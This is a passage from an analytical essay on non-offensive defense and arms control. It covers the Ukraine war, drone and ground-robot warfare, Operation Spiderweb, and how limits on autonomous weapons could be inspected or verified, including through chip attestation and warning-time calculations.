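A government cannot conclude from the rule that equal armies are safe. In the ten-sector example, the two armies were equal overall, but the attacker outnumbered the defender by more than three to one at the point of attack. Whether that attack succeeds depends on how quickly the defender can respond.

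Biddle concluded in 1989 that nobody had a tested theory of what makes an army better at attack or defense. He did find a recurring idea in the literature that a deep defense combined with counterattacks is strong, while a shallow and passive one gives attackers their best opportunities. This idea favors the SAS design over Hannig's barrier. It also suggests that the critics were right to object to passivity but too quick to assume that fixing it required an army able to invade.

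### What happened in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine has tested these arguments in combat. According to *Europe may be closer to deterrence than it realises*, published by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels research institute, most analysts thought Russia had an overwhelming conventional advantage when it invaded in 2022, yet four years later it had not achieved its main political aims. The Centre concludes that Europe needs to be able to promise Russia a war it cannot win, but does not need to match Russian forces under the old ratios.

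Large armored attacks have done badly on both sides. Russia's offensive in the winter of 2022 to 2023 gained very little, with heavy losses. Ukraine's counteroffensive the following summer, with Western tanks and newly trained brigades, ran into deep minefields under Russian fire and stopped far short of the Sea of Azov. That autumn Russia lost large numbers of armored vehicles in its assault on Avdiivka. Both armies then came to rely much more on small groups of infantry.

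Russia's main offensives in 2024 and 2025 advanced only tens of meters a day, averaged over months, and drones are a large part of the reason. By 2025 drones could hit vehicles ten kilometers or more behind the front on either side, and by most estimates they caused more than half of all losses. Russian infantry moved forward between Ukrainian positions in twos and threes, often on foot, and took ruined towns one by one. Conetta and Knight had expected an attack on the defensive web to slow down in much the same way.

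The advocates who thought accurate weapons would make all movement dangerous, including the defender's counterattacks, seem to have been right. The early warning about sea power in Japan's plan also seems right, because Ukraine, with hardly any navy, sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and drove much of the rest away from the Ukrainian coast.

Ukraine, however, was not practicing non-offensive defense. It had tanks, aircraft and a lot of artillery from the start, and it counterattacked whenever it could. Its most successful attack came in September 2022, when mobile troops broke through thinly held Russian lines and recovered most of the occupied part of the Kharkiv region within weeks. Russia then used the winter to lay mines and dig trenches, and Ukraine's better-equipped attack in 2023 failed. At the beginning of 2024, Russia still held almost a fifth of the country.

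The contrast between 2022 and 2023 fits Clausewitz's culminating point very well. In 2022, Ukraine recovered land when the Russian army had overextended itself and had not yet dug in. The critics were right that a defender needs troops who can exploit such a moment. Their argument explains 2023 less well, because Ukraine then had the armor they recommended and could not use it to retake the occupied land. Ukraine did not need to enter Russia for either attack.

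In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and within weeks held about 1,000 square kilometers of poorly defended land. By the following spring they had lost nearly all of it. The operation embarrassed the Russian government and forced it to bring up troops, as Huntington would have predicted, but it did not stop Russia's main offensive in eastern Ukraine.

Deep strikes have become far more important to Ukraine than invasion. Unterseher writes that until March 2024 Ukraine had mostly limited itself to driving the enemy out of its own territory, apart from a limited number of strikes on refineries and other supply targets in Russia, but that this restraint was already weakening. Ukraine later built large numbers of long-range drones and attacked refineries, depots, arms factories and, in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, bombers at bases deep inside Russia.

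The sanctuary problem explains much of this. Russian aircraft released glide bombs from beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defenses, and missiles and drones launched from inside Russia wrecked power stations every winter. No number of anti-tank teams could have prevented these attacks. Unterseher's objection that a deep strike can cost more than its target is also weaker now, since a long-range drone is much cheaper than the imported missile in his example. His doubts about the results hold up better, because Ukraine's strikes reduced Russia's fuel production and forced it to spread out its air defenses but did not make it end the war.

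Advocates can fairly cite Ukraine as evidence that dispersed troops with cheap, mostly short-range weapons can nearly halt a much larger army. Ukraine has also struck targets inside Russia, though, so it does not show that a state can do this without such strikes. Critics can point to Ukraine's growing arsenal of long-range drones as proof that a government under daily bombardment will want to strike the source, whatever its prewar doctrine. But non-offensive defense was meant above all to give up the ability to invade, and that ability has so far contributed little to Ukraine's survival.

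## The case that autonomous forces cannot be kept defensive

Suppose a government decides it doesn't need an invasion force, so it scraps its tanks and bridging equipment and buys only short-range weapons. The West German designers expected such limits to reassure neighbors because they were physical and didn't depend on what the government said or later wanted.

Software, cheap transport and ground robots have weakened those limits. A neighbor may now have good reason to worry even about a force with no tanks or long-range missiles.

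### Changing a weapon's role by software

A soldier with an anti-tank missile chooses what to fire at, but in an autonomous weapon, software specifies the targets, the area to search and whether a person must approve an attack. The owner can change all three without changing the hardware.

An attack drone with a range of 40 kilometers might be kept 10 kilometers behind a border, with software that confines it to its own side and lets it attack only armored vehicles. If the owner removes the boundary and adds radars and parked helicopters to the list of permitted targets, the same drone can open an offensive by destroying defenses up to 30 kilometers inside the neighboring country. Satellite pictures of the depot would look the same before and after the change. The owner could reprogram thousands of drones overnight, whereas West Germany would have had to find trucks and train supply troops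 before its army could leave the SAS web.

A treaty could try to freeze the software, but a defender needs to keep changing it, and Rosenberg wants updates to reach NATO units within weeks. A rival would have to pick out one dangerous change from a steady stream of harmless ones. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in cyber conflict. A government that captured an AI agent inside its networks might learn the agent's purpose by interrogating it, but that purpose would reveal little about the attacker's intentions if the attacker could quickly give the agent new instructions.

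A software update cannot add fuel, a bigger warhead or a new sensor. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) argues that such physical limits can reassure a rival, and gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defense system. Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles but did poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to rely on it in Europe, because it could protect against Iran but do little against Russia's own missiles.

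When the United States built land-based Aegis sites in Romania and Poland, Russia objected that the launchers could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. American officials answered that the sites lacked the software and fire-control equipment needed to fire them. They may well have been right, but Russia could not confirm this from satellite pictures, which show launchers but not software.

### Carrying short-range weapons to the target

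Galtung counted a weapon as defensive partly because a short range made it useless outside its owner's territory. That holds only if the owner fires it from home. What matters to the target is:

reach = distance carried + range

Galtung's test measures only the range. A truck or cargo ship can make the distance carried thousands of kilometers.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers in an operation it called Spiderweb, which it had spent 18 months preparing. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, agents smuggled small drones costing $600 to $1,000 each into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying parked near the air bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control, and 117 drones flew out.

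In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drones reached four Russian bases. The nearest was about 470 kilometers from Ukraine, and the farthest, Belaya in Siberia, was more than 4,000 kilometers away. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that a fifth attack, on the Ukrainka base, failed because the munitions exploded on the way. Analysts at NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, put the drones' range at little more than ten kilometers, and the trucks carrying them stopped 5 to 10 kilometers from their targets. The drones' own range was therefore less than half of one percent of the distance from Ukraine to Belaya.

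Short range even helped the attack. Ukrainian military sources told CEPA, a research institute in Washington, that Russian air defenses were stopping more of Ukraine's larger long-range drones. The small drones were easy to hide and took off so close to the bases that the defenses had no time to react.

AI played a smaller part than some early accounts suggested. Zelensky said each drone had its own operator in Ukraine. The operators controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks, and ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, kept the drones steady when the signal lagged. The SBU said some drones lost their signal and used AI to finish the mission along a planned route. Planners had also reportedly trained image-recognition software on Soviet aircraft in Ukrainian museums to pick out weak points such as fuel tanks. CSIS thinks such software probably helped the operators but found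 no public confirmation that any drone attacked by itself, and CEPA found no direct evidence that AI guided the final approach.

Spiderweb is therefore strong evidence about range but weak evidence about AI. Better AI would still make such an attack easier to repeat. Russia can shut down mobile networks around its bases, but a drone that finds its own target needs neither a network nor a pilot.

The damage was probably smaller than Ukraine claimed:

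| Source | Estimate of Russian losses |
|---|---|
| **Ukraine** | 41 aircraft hit, including 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers |
| **Janes** | 12 aircraft destroyed, 2 damaged and 8 possibly damaged |
| **CEPA, citing open-source estimates** | At least 22 destroyed or damaged |

Janes matched video of the attack with satellite pictures taken before and after it, which makes its count the most reliable. Its three figures add up to 22, so they match CEPA's total only if every doubtful case counts as damage. Some hits may also have gone unseen, since Tochnyi, a group that analyzes public images of the war, found video from only 41 of the 117 drones. But even by Janes' count of aircraft destroyed, Russia lost eleven bombers of types it no longer builds, and all the drones together cost no more than about $117,000.

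Israel did something similar less than two weeks later. As its aircraft began bombing Iran on 13 June, explosive drones took off from a base that Israeli agents had set up near Tehran and attacked surface-to-surface missile launchers. Other weapons, hidden in smuggled vehicles, disabled air defenses, an Israeli official said in Ynet's *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals*. Israel Hayom's *How Mossad managed to attack Iran from within* (2025), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of drones entered Iran through commercial channels and that dozens of missiles were disabled before launch.

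These details come largely from Israeli sources, and Israel had an interest in making Iran's government feel exposed. They are harder to check than the losses at the Russian bases. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, judged that the covert attacks had probably hampered Iran's immediate retaliation with ballistic missiles. Iran first responded about six hours later, by launching more than 100 drones.

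The Israeli case is more troubling for non-offensive defense. Israel also had long-range aircraft, but it used short-range drones to destroy weapons that Iran would have fired back. A state with no long-range weapons could try the same thing. Its neighbor could count all its missiles and airfields and still not know what was inside the trucks and shipping containers that crossed the border each day.

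### Taking ground without tanks

In the 1980s, an army without tanks could not break through a defended border in Europe. Its neighbors could count tanks from the air, so a lack of them was good evidence of defensive intent. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes most of the ground robots in Ukraine as looking like flatbed trolleys on tracks. If machines like these can take ground, a lack of tanks is much weaker evidence of defensive intent.

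On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had, for the first time in the war, taken an enemy position using only drones and ground robots. In the speech, which his office published as *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026), he said that the Russians had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and suffered no losses. He did not say where or when this happened, which unit took the position or how large it was.

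The Ukrainian military analyst Ivan Stupak told The Moscow Times that the position Kyiv says it seized with drones and robots was probably small and secondary. The experts quoted in the article, *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), considered the announcement mainly a public relations move. Other references to the capture add little evidence. General Gent offered it as proof that NATO needed its autonomous zone now, but he was citing press reports, as Ruitenberg notes.

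It may not have been the first such capture either. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade made the same claim about an attack in the Kharkiv region. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, a robot carrying explosives approached a ruined dugout, and the Russians inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. Aerial drones then led two prisoners to the Ukrainian lines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that Ukrainian infantry moved in to occupy the position after the machines had taken it. Zelensky did not say who held the position taken in 2026.

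Most likely, remote-controlled rather than autonomous machines forced a few soldiers out of a minor position. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that people still steer most ground robots by radio, which an enemy can jam, or through a fiber-optic cable, which can break and limits how far the robot can go. Software mostly helps with narrow tasks such as marking enemy positions. Robots on wheels or tracks also struggle on ground that a soldier could climb or wade across. RAND expected robots to support infantry more than replace them.

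Ukraine's ground robots carried out about 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026 and more than 25,000 in August alone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Many of these were supply and evacuation missions. In September, Ukraine used heavy drones to drop armed robots behind Russian lines (Udinmwen 2026, *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots*). The Third Army Corps, which has led much of this work, wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year. But robots still cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

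That autumn the corps tried a much larger attack near Lyman, with 28 robots and no infantry. Eighteen carried anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were packed with explosives, according to *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, from the Ukrainian channel 24 Канал. Russian drones stopped them. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) thinks the failure will matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

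Observers can also infer little about an owner's plans from a robot's design. One Ukrainian model, the Droid TW-12.7, held frontline positions for 45 days in a row, according to the military news site We Are The Mighty. In July 2026, a Ukrainian assault regiment used the same model and aerial drones to destroy a Russian position.

Supplies are a bigger obstacle to an invasion by robots. If an advancing brigade needs 400 tons of fuel, ammunition and food a day, and each robot carries 200 kilograms, the brigade would need 2,000 robot trips a day. In August, Ukraine's ground robots together averaged about 800 missions a day, along a front of some 1,200 kilometers. A long advance would still need columns of trucks, which a neighbor could see. Self-driving trucks would put fewer soldiers at risk, but *Swords and Shields* points out that a convoy without people might respond badly to an ambush.

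Seizing a border town a few kilometers away would take far fewer supplies. NATO's planners fear this kind of quick land grab, and an attacker could prepare a force of small robots for one in ordinary warehouses.

### AI models that plan for attack and defense

Armies increasingly use general AI models for planning, choosing targets and moving supplies, which are office work as much as fieldwork. *The GPT Dilemma*, which Hickey wrote while at OpenAI, is about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that their owners can adapt to many tasks. Hickey argues that states will want these models throughout their economies, but that the same models will strengthen their armed forces. A rival will then struggle to tell whether a country is building up its industry or preparing for war.

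Hickey looks for the points where an outsider could tell civilian from military use:

| Stage | Distinguishability |
|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power |
| **Capabilities** | Falls as models become more general and learn more about militarily useful subjects |
| **Use in a system** | High for hardware, medium for software |
| **Deployment** | Rises if military and civilian versions specialize, falls if civilian advances carry over |

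Hickey expresses the carry-over from civilian to military abilities as a ratio. If an x percent improvement in civilian abilities improves military abilities by y percent, the ratio is y/x, and a value close to 1 means that any civilian advance is also a military one. Hickey thought the ratio was low in 2024, when the leading developers were all American and armies had barely begun to use their models, but that estimate is probably out of date.

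Hickey argues that a rival must tell military uses of AI from civilian ones before it can ask whether they are offensive. Even a complete solution to that problem would leave non-offensive defense with the harder one of telling defensive military uses from offensive ones. A state with a defensive army would openly use AI for military purposes, and its neighbor would need to know whether the army was using its planning software to prepare to hold a river or to cross it. A program that sends shells to depots inside the SAS web could also send them to a bridgehead on the far bank.

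Some tasks are easier to classify as offensive or defensive. Lohn warns that people overstate how much attack and defense have in common in cyber conflict. Both sides search for weaknesses in software, but other tasks clearly belong to one side, such as requiring a second password for defense or wiping an enemy's disks for attack. The same is true of military planning. A model that its owner has trained further on the load limits of a neighbor's bridges is probably meant for operations abroad. Hickey thinks this later, specialized training data is better evidence of an owner's purpose than the huge general collection used at the start. But such training takes few resources, so an owner could do it shortly before an attack.

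#### Hickey's proposals

Hickey takes his main lessons from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side could recognize the weapons, and inspectors could count them, read their serial numbers and watch them being destroyed.

He would have governments start by agreeing on red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves. They would also share the results of tests on their models, first with allies and later, on less sensitive subjects, with rivals. His most original idea is a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", whose members would test one another's models directly. It is named after the agreement that let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

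Hickey sees the most promise in using AI to watch for violations. Analysts have more satellite and sensor data than they can review, and a model could combine photographs, infrared images and radio signals. A cheater would then have to fake all of them consistently. He also proposes limiting the weapons that models may control, because hardware is easier to identify than software.

Limits on hardware look much more useful for non-offensive defense than the proposals to test a neighbor's model. Hardware is also what the advocates of the 1980s wanted to count. Testing would show what a model can do, but its ability to plan an attack is hardly in doubt. Hickey concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon uses, since its owner can easily change the software. Governments would also hide their most worrying results, such as an ability to find mobile nuclear launchers.

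### What the advocates can answer

Møller judged a military's whole posture rather than its individual weapons, so a drone or robot that can both attack and defend is a problem for Galtung's test but not necessarily for Møller's.

His argument is most convincing about ground robots. To conquer a country, an army has to bring fuel forward, repair bridges, guard prisoners and control towns, and most of that remains visible. The failed attack near Lyman also suggests that cheap drones can stop robots as well as tanks. If so, the world may still be in the situation Jervis thought most common, in which defense has the advantage even though offensive and defensive forces look alike. This is less reassuring for a small country whose capital is close to the border.

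An army that uses planning software to rehearse mostly in simulation may hold fewer exercises for its neighbors to watch, leaving them with less evidence for judging it. General Galvin judged the Soviet army partly by its exercises. The software does not create the means to invade, however. General staffs have always been able to plan for both attack and defense, and a perfect plan for crossing a river is useless without boats or bridges.

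Software updates are a bigger problem for Møller, because plans and training are part of a military posture and software now contains some of both. A designer can reduce the problem by choosing machines with limits that no update can remove, such as a fixed mount or a short control cable. But these limits would also take away much of what makes drones attractive to a defender, above all their ability to gather quickly where the enemy attacks.

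Looking at the whole posture helps least with Spiderweb, because the operation needed cheap drones, ordinary trucks and a phone network, which almost every state has or can buy. It took no land, but it still broke Afheldt's rule against posing a threat. Russia could have followed his rule about targets by putting its bombers in shelters or spreading them out. But the state that feels threatened has to take those steps itself, and its neighbor cannot provide the same protection by giving up weapons.

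## Can limits on autonomous forces be checked, and how fast could they be undone?

A state that gives up the means of invasion wants its neighbor to see that it has done so, and the neighbor wants to find out in time if the state reverses that decision. Inspections could serve both purposes, but the inspectors would be working for a possible enemy and might learn how to defeat the army they inspect.

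The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe build a theory of arms control around this problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), based on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. When the uses look alike, governments have to monitor each other more closely to catch a cheater. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will see while examining it.

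To score distinguishability, Vaynman and Volpe ask what a technology looks like, how its makers develop it, how its owners deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. To score integration, they ask how many uses it has and how much each unit costs. They scored 24 technologies and split some of them at dates when their character changed, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
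|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions differ** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few technical obstacles to a treaty | 16 cases, including warships, tanks and aircraft. Treaties rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | 6 cases, including the production of nuclear material. Treaties need intrusive or narrow checks | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones since 2006. Almost no treaties |

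Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on them, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The Americans asked for inspections to tell them apart, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so the two governments could agree on limits without inspections. Better satellites and more equal arsenals could also help explain the agreement. On satellites, Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate stressed the physical differences between missiles and space rockets, not better pictures of them.

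By contrast, three rounds of talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 ended without agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused.

Drones also changed category as civilian and military models became more alike. In 1987, when nearly all drones were military, governments agreed to restrict exports of those able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The resemblance grew after American regulators issued the first commercial drone license in 2006. By 2012 the export rules covered only 7 percent of drone systems, and Vaynman and Volpe found no new agreement on drones up to 2020.

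Five cases are limited evidence that a whole class of technology is beyond control. One of them, biotechnology, did get a treaty, though without any way to verify compliance. Another, motor vehicles, is weak evidence because governments have rarely had a reason to limit them. Vaynman and Volpe also deliberately leave politics out of their analysis.

The theory concerns civilian against military use, and only part of it carries over to defensive against offensive use. A tank scores high for distinguishability because it is easy to tell apart from civilian vehicles, but a neighbor can't tell from that score whether the tank will cross the border. The argument about exposure applies fully and may even be stronger here, because inspectors judging a whole posture have to look at supplies, readiness and bases, which are the things an enemy would most like to know about. Conversion speed also carries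 over, but here it means how quickly a defensive force could become an invading one. The distinction between civilian and military use still matters for that speed, because borrowing from the civilian economy may be the quickest way to fill a gap in an army.

### Limits an inspector can see

Governments know how to count military equipment. NATO reports thousands of inspections and evaluation visits under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. But since the invasion of Ukraine, Western policy has excluded military inspections in Russia and Belarus, according to the European Leadership Network (2025). Djokic (2025) reports in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans* that four Balkan countries still carry out a 1996 agreement that limits their major weapons and provides for inspections, despite increased tensions there. None of these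 arrangements was designed for autonomous forces, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2025), a German political foundation, leaves autonomous weapons out of its proposals for reviving conventional arms control in Europe.

An inspector of a defensive posture would look mainly for the things an invader needs:

| Item | How to check it | What the check exposes | Signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuel or battery range** | Measure a random sample of drones | Payload and endurance | Larger battery packs, long test flights |
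| **Fixed launchers** | Satellite pictures, visits to the mounts | Exact positions | Empty mounts, new carrier vehicles |
| **Transport vehicles** | Count trucks and supply units | How fast reserves can move | Requisition orders, drivers called up |
| **Bridging** | Count sets in engineers' depots | Which rivers the army can cross at home | New orders, river-crossing exercises |
| **Munitions stocks** | Count bunkers, open a sample | How long the defender can fight | Rail shipments, extra factory shifts |
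| **Mobile air defense** | Count vehicles and radars | Gaps in coverage | Deliveries, training with advancing units |
| **Forward bases** | Satellite pictures, visits | The plan of defense | New fuel tanks, heavier traffic |

Random sampling works well for checking physical limits. Suppose a state has 5,000 short-range drones and has secretly fitted 250 of them with larger batteries. An inspector who opens 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the modified drones. But technicians could fit the larger batteries after the inspector leaves, so a treaty would do better to limit the frame and motors, which determine how much weight a drone can lift. Even then, the owner could replace part of the warhead with more battery. And a limit on range would not have stopped Operation Spiderweb, whose drones traveled most of the way by truck.

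Fixed launchers are the easiest item to check but among the most dangerous to reveal, because an inspector who confirms a launcher's position also gives the enemy a target. The SAS web has the same problem, since it depends on hidden teams and many small camouflaged depots. Openness is therefore riskier for a dispersed defense than for a tank army whose barracks are already visible from space.

Inspectors could avoid much of this by concentrating on equipment the state says it does not have. Counting bridging sets and supply trucks exposes less than mapping anti-tank teams. But inspectors would have to be able to search anywhere that equipment might be hidden. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which covers 99 inspection arrangements created between 1959 and 2015, finds that inspectors from international institutions usually get the wider access such a search needs, while those sent by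 a rival state examine single items in more depth.

Limits on military bridging equipment are much easier to check than limits on trucks. Bridging equipment is bulky, has few civilian uses and shows up well in satellite pictures when it is parked outdoors. An inspector can count the army's own trucks, but civilian trucks are everywhere, and the count means little if the government can take more from freight companies in a week.

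Mobile air defense falls in between. Vaynman and Volpe rate air defense as easy to recognize and slow to improvise, because civilian radars and research rockets do not meet military requirements. It also works alongside almost every other part of an army, so inspecting its radars closely would reveal a great deal. Inspectors could limit what they learn by counting vehicles from outside. However, the rating covers the years to 2020, and drones that hunt other drones are much easier to carry on an ordinary pickup truck than an anti-aircraft missile battery.

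Munitions are harder to check, because the stocks are under cover and an enemy who knew their size could work out when the defender would run out. Governments could inspect the factories instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military production would be feasible within two to four years, and that the main obstacles would be a lack of political will and the loss of secrecy. That estimate concerns especially powerful new weapons, which need unusual factories, while cheap drones can be made in ordinary ones. The paper also suggests tracking the production of robots and their parts as an early sign of automation, which might help a neighbor notice a sudden increase in ground robots.

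After the First World War, the Allies tried to limit German arms production by inspecting factories. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, and inspectors struggled to tell which machines were meant for weapons. One firm made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits, which Germany tolerated because it had lost the war.

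### Limits in software

The simplest software limit is a boundary that a drone is programmed not to cross. Civilian drones have used such boundaries for years, but their makers can easily remove them. In January 2025 the Chinese manufacturer DJI replaced its forced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. A military boundary also works only while the drone can determine its position. If jamming prevents that, the drone can either stop, which leaves the defender without a weapon, or fly on and perhaps cross the border.

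An inspector could ask to read the program, but the German physicist Jürgen Altmann, who has studied arms control verification since the 1980s, thinks armed forces would find this far too intrusive. He also thinks it would settle little, because the owner could load a different version soon afterward. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) is about a ban on weapons that attack without human control, but the objections apply equally to a boundary set in software. ICRAC (2018), a group of scholars that campaigns for limits on military robots, calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. Even a weapon's buyer may be unable to check its software. The Future Society, a policy research group, reports that African states buying such weapons often cannot independently verify the part that shapes targeting.

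The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI offers no comparable measurement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the same point about data centers, where permitted and banned computations leave no physical traces to distinguish them.

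Many proposals therefore focus on monitoring the very large computers that train the most advanced models. This would do little for non-offensive defense, because a drone needs only a small model to recognize a radar. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concedes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

#### Hardware that reports its own program

A chip can help an inspector confirm which program it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it computes a short code, or hash, from the program it has loaded. Changing a single character of the program changes the hash. The chip signs the hash with its key, and the inspector compares the signed hash with that of the program both governments accepted. The inspector can do this without taking the weapon apart, but somebody on the inspector's side must already have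 approved the program.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates how close such methods are to use in AI agreements:

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Physical inspection** | Usable now |
| **Locating a chip by signal delay** | Near-term in software, but more research needed for tamper-resistant hardware |
| **Reporting which program is running** | More research needed for use in agreements |
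| **Approval by several governments' keys** | Speculative, with no prototype |

The ratings are for chips in data centers, and weapons are a harder case. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, can already produce signed reports of this kind. But a drone would carry something closer to the secure hardware in small devices, where researchers keep finding flaws, and the drone's owner would have years to work on that hardware in a workshop. Ansari thinks agreements should aim for hardware that shows whether anyone has tampered with it, since nobody can promise that hardware will withstand a determined state.

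Timing a chip's replies can show roughly how far away it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometers away. This could show that drones in storage are still somewhere near their declared depot. The method is much too coarse to show which side of a border they are on, and a jammed drone could not reply at all.

Shared keys could stop an owner from quietly removing a limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that accept new software only when all or most parties to an agreement have signed it. On a tense border, this would give each army a veto over the other's updates. No Russian government would sign an update that made NATO's drones harder to jam. Russia would also want to read the code before signing, and would learn from it how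 to fool the drones. The two sides could require shared signatures only for the software that keeps the drones inside a boundary, but the owner could then feed that software a false position.

Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone whose hardware could prove that it is set for defense only, perhaps because a language model controlling it has been trained to refuse offensive missions. They count this among their most speculative ideas and acknowledge two of the main difficulties. In a war, the owner might swap the restricted chip for an ordinary one. Governments would also have to decide whether hitting a launcher inside the enemy's country is defense, the problem Galtung had with interdiction forty years earlier.

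Cheating would show up as a broken seal, a wrong code or a missing report. The owner could blame a missing report on a fault or enemy jamming. A government could also stop reporting when a crisis begins. Its neighbor would learn that something had changed, but not whether the drones were about to attack or had just received better protection against jamming.

#### Checking after an attack

Altmann proposes checking how states have used their weapons. The owner records what the operator saw and ordered, along with what the weapon did, and keeps the recording secret. Inspectors receive only its hash. Months later, when the recording no longer has military value, they can ask for it and compute the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the recording. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, also proposes examining drones that have been shot down. A drone with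 no specialized AI chip probably needed an operator to attack, and one with no means of receiving commands probably attacked by itself.

These methods suit rules about how states may use weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe also consider more promising than limits on owning technologies like AI. The methods do little for a country that fears a surprise attack. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a system gives no warning if it detects a violation only after the decisive step. He is writing about limits on training AI models, but the point applies here too.

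Altmann's technique could still help with the hidden depots. A state could give inspectors one hash for each depot, computed from its location, its contents and some random characters that stop anyone from guessing those details. The inspectors would pick a few hashes and visit only those depots, so the rest would stay secret. Any depot they found that matched none of the hashes would be a violation.

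### How much warning a neighbor would get

Whether a limit is worth checking depends on time. Let C be the conversion time, D the time a neighbor needs to detect the conversion, and P the time it needs to prepare its defense. The neighbor is safe from surprise only if:

C − D > P

The left side is the warning time. D includes the time a government takes to believe what it sees. Satellites showed Russian troops gathering around Ukraine for months before the February 2022 invasion, but Ukraine began calling up its reservists only in the last days before it.

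In a hypothetical case, state A keeps 5,000 attack drones and a large force of ground robots near its border with B, which needs 30 days to call up reserves and lay mines. At first, only software restrains A's force. If A has to swap a chip in every drone, and each swap takes half an hour, 100 technicians can finish in 25 hours. If the whole conversion takes two days, B has at most two days' warning, even if it detects the change immediately.

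Inspection cannot make up for a limit that can be undone quickly, because the warning it gives can never be longer than the time needed to undo the limit. Before negotiators argue about access to software, they therefore need to find a limit that takes longer to undo than the neighbor takes to prepare.

Now suppose A's force also lacks supply trucks, bridging and mobile air defense. A can work on all of these at once, so the slowest one sets the conversion time. How long that is depends on whether civilian goods will do:

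| Days needed | Software limit only | Parts also missing, military replacements | Parts also missing, civilian substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change the software** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Trucks and drivers** | – | 90 | 10 |
| **Bridging and crews** | – | 150 | 40 |
| **Mobile air defense** | – | 180 | 60 |
| **Conversion time** | 2 | 180 | 60 |
| **Detection time** | 0 at best | 60 | 40 |
| **Warning time** | 2 at most | 120 | 20 |
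| **Enough for B, which needs 30?** | No | Yes | No |

The table also indicates how often inspectors should visit. In the middle case, B is safe if it discovers the conversion within 150 days, and inspections every 60 days ensure at least two visits in that time. If each visit has a 70 percent chance of exposing the conversion, A has a 9 percent chance of escaping both. With civilian substitutes, B has only 30 days, so the same schedule has an even chance of producing a visit in time, and the chance of catching A falls to 35 percent.

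B can also improve its position by preparing faster. If it keeps a web of teams on duty with obstacles already in place, it might need only 10 days to prepare, and 20 days' warning would be enough. A neighbor with a good standing defense can therefore accept weaker inspections than one that relies on slow mobilization. This is an advantage when both sides adopt such a defense.

Physical limits can give good warning of an invasion that requires a long advance, but almost none of a short-range strike. A's drones need no bridges or supply columns to destroy B's radars on the first morning, so the conversion time for that attack is still two days. A would also need little transport to seize a town 10 kilometers away.

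### Would civilian substitutes defeat the check?

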